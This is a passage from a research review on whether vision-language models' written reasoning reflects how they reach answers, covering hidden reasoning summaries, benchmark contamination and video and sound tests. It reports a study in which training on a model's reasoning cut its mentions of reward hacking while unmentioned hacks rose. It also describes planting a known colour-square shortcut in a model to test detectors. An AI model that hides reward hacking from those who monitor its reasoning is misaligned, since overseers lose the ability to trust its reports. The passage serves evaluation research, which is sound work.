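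Barez and colleagues would not rely on written reasoning without additional verification. Nwadike and colleagues accept that the text can be unfaithful, but see this as something to measure and improve. They propose changing a step that should affect the solution and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Both groups want verification and differ mostly over how much to use written reasoning in the meantime. An explanation that is often right can help a developer look for bugs, but a doctor deciding whether to trust one diagnosis needs stronger evidence.

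Researchers who prefer internal evidence can point to results that no written explanation would have provided, such as the few attention heads that Lietzow and colleagues linked to answers about an object's usual colour. Nwadike and colleagues object to relying on such evidence only because outsiders can't examine the internal activity of most leading models, which makes written reasoning easier to use across different systems. That advantage shrinks if outsiders can't read the reasoning either.

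### Reasoning that outsiders can't read

The largest developers now show users at most a summary of a model's reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original text. The newest Claude models return the summary only if the user asks for it. OpenAI also offers optional summaries and no access to the original reasoning, according to its current documentation. Google's *Gemini thinking*, whose examples use Gemini 3.5 Flash, also describes "thought summaries".

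When a summary of a model's reasoning doesn't mention a planted cue, it's hard to tell whether the model never mentioned it or the summariser dropped it. Summaries could lose many of these mentions, since Young found that text-only models often mentioned hints in their thinking but left them out of their final answers. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summariser could reasonably leave out a cue such as a professor's opinion if the rest of the reasoning was about geometry.

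Testers used to get around this by asking the model to reason in its visible answer, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did with Gemini, but several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2, may now refuse requests for their internal reasoning. The deletion test is also hard to run because users can't turn thinking off in Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the setting that turns reasoning off.

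The interfaces also block most edits to earlier reasoning. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the user sends back in the next turn. If the visible field was empty and the user writes new reasoning into it, the server ignores the new text and restores the original. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes a piece of reasoning if the user has edited anything before it. A tester who swapped the photograph and left the model's existing reasoning in place, as Shi, Yang and colleagues did with open models, would therefore lose the reasoning the test depends on.

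Some experiments are still possible without reading the hidden reasoning, because OpenAI's rule allows users to add new material after it. A tester could stop when a model outputs a request for a drawing, make two copies of the conversation, and return the correct drawing in one and a corrupted drawing in the other. Comparing the answers would measure the drawing's effect. Both copies would contain the same reasoning up to that point, which would remove some of the random variation present in See2Think, where the two conditions used separate runs.

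Some of a model's computation may never appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. This is a third-hand account of a planned feature, so it is weak evidence about the released models. If such techniques became common, the case for evaluating written reasoning would weaken, because a model could do more steps before writing anything. Nwadike and colleagues expect these designs to keep a cap on internal steps, since an unlimited number would be hard to run efficiently on current hardware.

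### Test items that enter the training data

Once researchers publish a benchmark, its items can end up in the training data of later models. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two forms of contamination. In dataset contamination, the model has seen the test items, or close copies, and can recall the answers. In task contamination, it has seen many other examples of the same kind of problem. They compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason through the next problem, while the second may only need to recognize a familiar pattern.

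Task contamination may be the harder problem for tests of why a model gave its answer. A model trained on many CounterCount pictures might learn that a familiar animal in a realistic generated image often has the wrong number of legs. It could then count carefully on test pictures but still rely on its prior for ordinary photographs. MedScope-4B shows that this can happen with other edits, since training on erased lesions made it good at those but no better on unedited colonoscopy frames.

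Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj describe how benchmark designers have responded to contamination. Early designers kept the test answers private. Later ones looked for overlap between test items and training data, although they often couldn't see the training data. A newer approach is to keep adding new items, such as questions that people write to defeat current models or questions about events after a model's training ended.

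New test items take little work to make if a program generates them. Chartographer can generate new charts from new data, and a program could redraw the polygon scenes with different shapes. Edited photographs take longer because people have to check that each edit worked. New items stop a model from recalling old answers, but they don't remove patterns shared by the whole benchmark. The text-only X-ray model in the MIRAGE study did well on private test questions because those questions followed the same patterns as the public ones.

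### Explanations as training targets

A score can also lose its value if developers train models to improve it. Training for accuracy can produce models that give right answers for the wrong reasons, and training for better explanation scores can produce text that satisfies the grader without a matching change in behaviour.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a clear example involving reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of Argon or any other production model.

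According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant after the thoughts were no longer visible. Google takes this as evidence that training directly on the thoughts caused the decline in hacking-related words.

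If the 26% rise in associated features means that 100 hacks became 126, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. By this rough calculation, which is not in Google's report, most of the change would have come from additional hacks that the model didn't report. Someone who tracked only the wording would have seen a 61% improvement.

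Google could detect the problem because it had evidence of hacking that didn't depend on the model's explanations. Planted-cue tests provide similar evidence, since the tester can see whether the answer follows the cue, but a benchmark that grades only the written steps does not. The training run measured reward hacking, not answers about pictures, so it doesn't show that the same problem has occurred on a visual benchmark.

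Rewarding good explanations has its own risks. When Barrios and Jin rewarded a model for matching reference steps, its step score almost doubled, partly because it wrote more steps in the style of the references. Similarly, a model trained to mention every hint in the prompt would get a perfect acknowledgment rate even if it still followed every misleading hint, or named hints that did not affect its answer. It is safer to keep these scores out of training and report them with a measure of what the model did.

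### Checking a test with a known shortcut

Most of the validation in these studies compares a judge model's labels with human labels. That shows whether the judge reads the explanation as a person would, but people don't know what caused the tested model's answer either. A better check would use models whose shortcuts are known in advance.

One way to make such a model is to train a shortcut into it. Suppose the training pictures have a small coloured square in the corner, red when option A is correct, blue when option B is correct, and so on. The trainer confirms that changing the square changes the model's answers on new pictures. Other researchers, who don't know about the square, then apply their tests. A second model, trained on the same pictures with randomly coloured squares, serves as a control.

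The tests should give different results:

- **Removing the image** would lower the model's accuracy, because the square would disappear too. The model would appear to rely on legitimate visual evidence.
- **Adding a leg** without changing the square should expose the model, since its answer would stay the same.
- **Grading the steps** would miss the shortcut if the explanation described the dog's legs correctly.
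- **Editing what the explanation cites** should expose it if the explanation cited the legs.
- **Planting a cue** would reveal it only if a tester happened to try coloured squares.

With several models that use the shortcut and several that don't, researchers could estimate how often a test detects the shortcut and how often it raises a false alarm. Both rates affect how likely a flag is to be correct. Suppose a test flags 80% of models that use the shortcut and 30% of those that don't. If 20 out of 100 models use it, the test flags 16 of them and 24 of the others, so only 40% of its flags are correct.

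A model known to reach its answers by a legitimate process would also be useful for checking these tests. For CLEVR-style scenes, such a system could list the objects, translate the question into a small program and run it on the list, with the program itself serving as the explanation. This system should pass a test of faithfulness. If it fails because a harmless paraphrase changed the wording of an answer, the test is flawed.

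The closest thing in the MIRAGE study is the text-only X-ray model, which couldn't receive images but wrote convincing explanations. An explanation test that this model can pass is not a suitable test of whether a model looks at the image. But this model is an extreme case, and detecting it doesn't show that a test can detect a model that uses both the legs and the square. Researchers could vary the strength of the shortcut by making the square correct in 60%, 80% or 100% of the training pictures. Even then, a shortcut added by extra training may be easier to find than one a model picked up from billions of web pages.

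### Video and sound

In these studies, the evidence for video and sound comes mainly from tests that remove inputs or change answer options. The MIRAGE study included two video benchmarks, Zhang, Li and Fernando replaced the wrong options in a video benchmark, and *Modality Fault Lines* tested models that also take sound. CounterCount, EDCT and See2Think use still images, as do the main planted-cue experiments.

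Editing a video is harder than editing an image because the change must be consistent over time. If a dog has a fifth leg in one frame and not in the next, the flicker could reveal the edit. Erasing a leg from a single frame shows little about whether the model used it, because the leg may be visible a second later. A tester could instead shuffle the frames or repeat one frame throughout to test whether the model needs the order of events.

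Sound gives a model another way to reach the same answer. It can identify a dog from a bark and answer "four" from its prior, without using the picture. To separate text, images and sound as SRCoD separates images and text, a tester would need eight conditions instead of four, one for each combination of inputs. Conflicting inputs can reduce this work. If a video shows a hen but plays a bark, and the question is how many legs the animal has, an answer of "four" suggests that the model relied on the sound. "Two" suggests that it used the picture, although it may have recognised the hen without looking at its legs.
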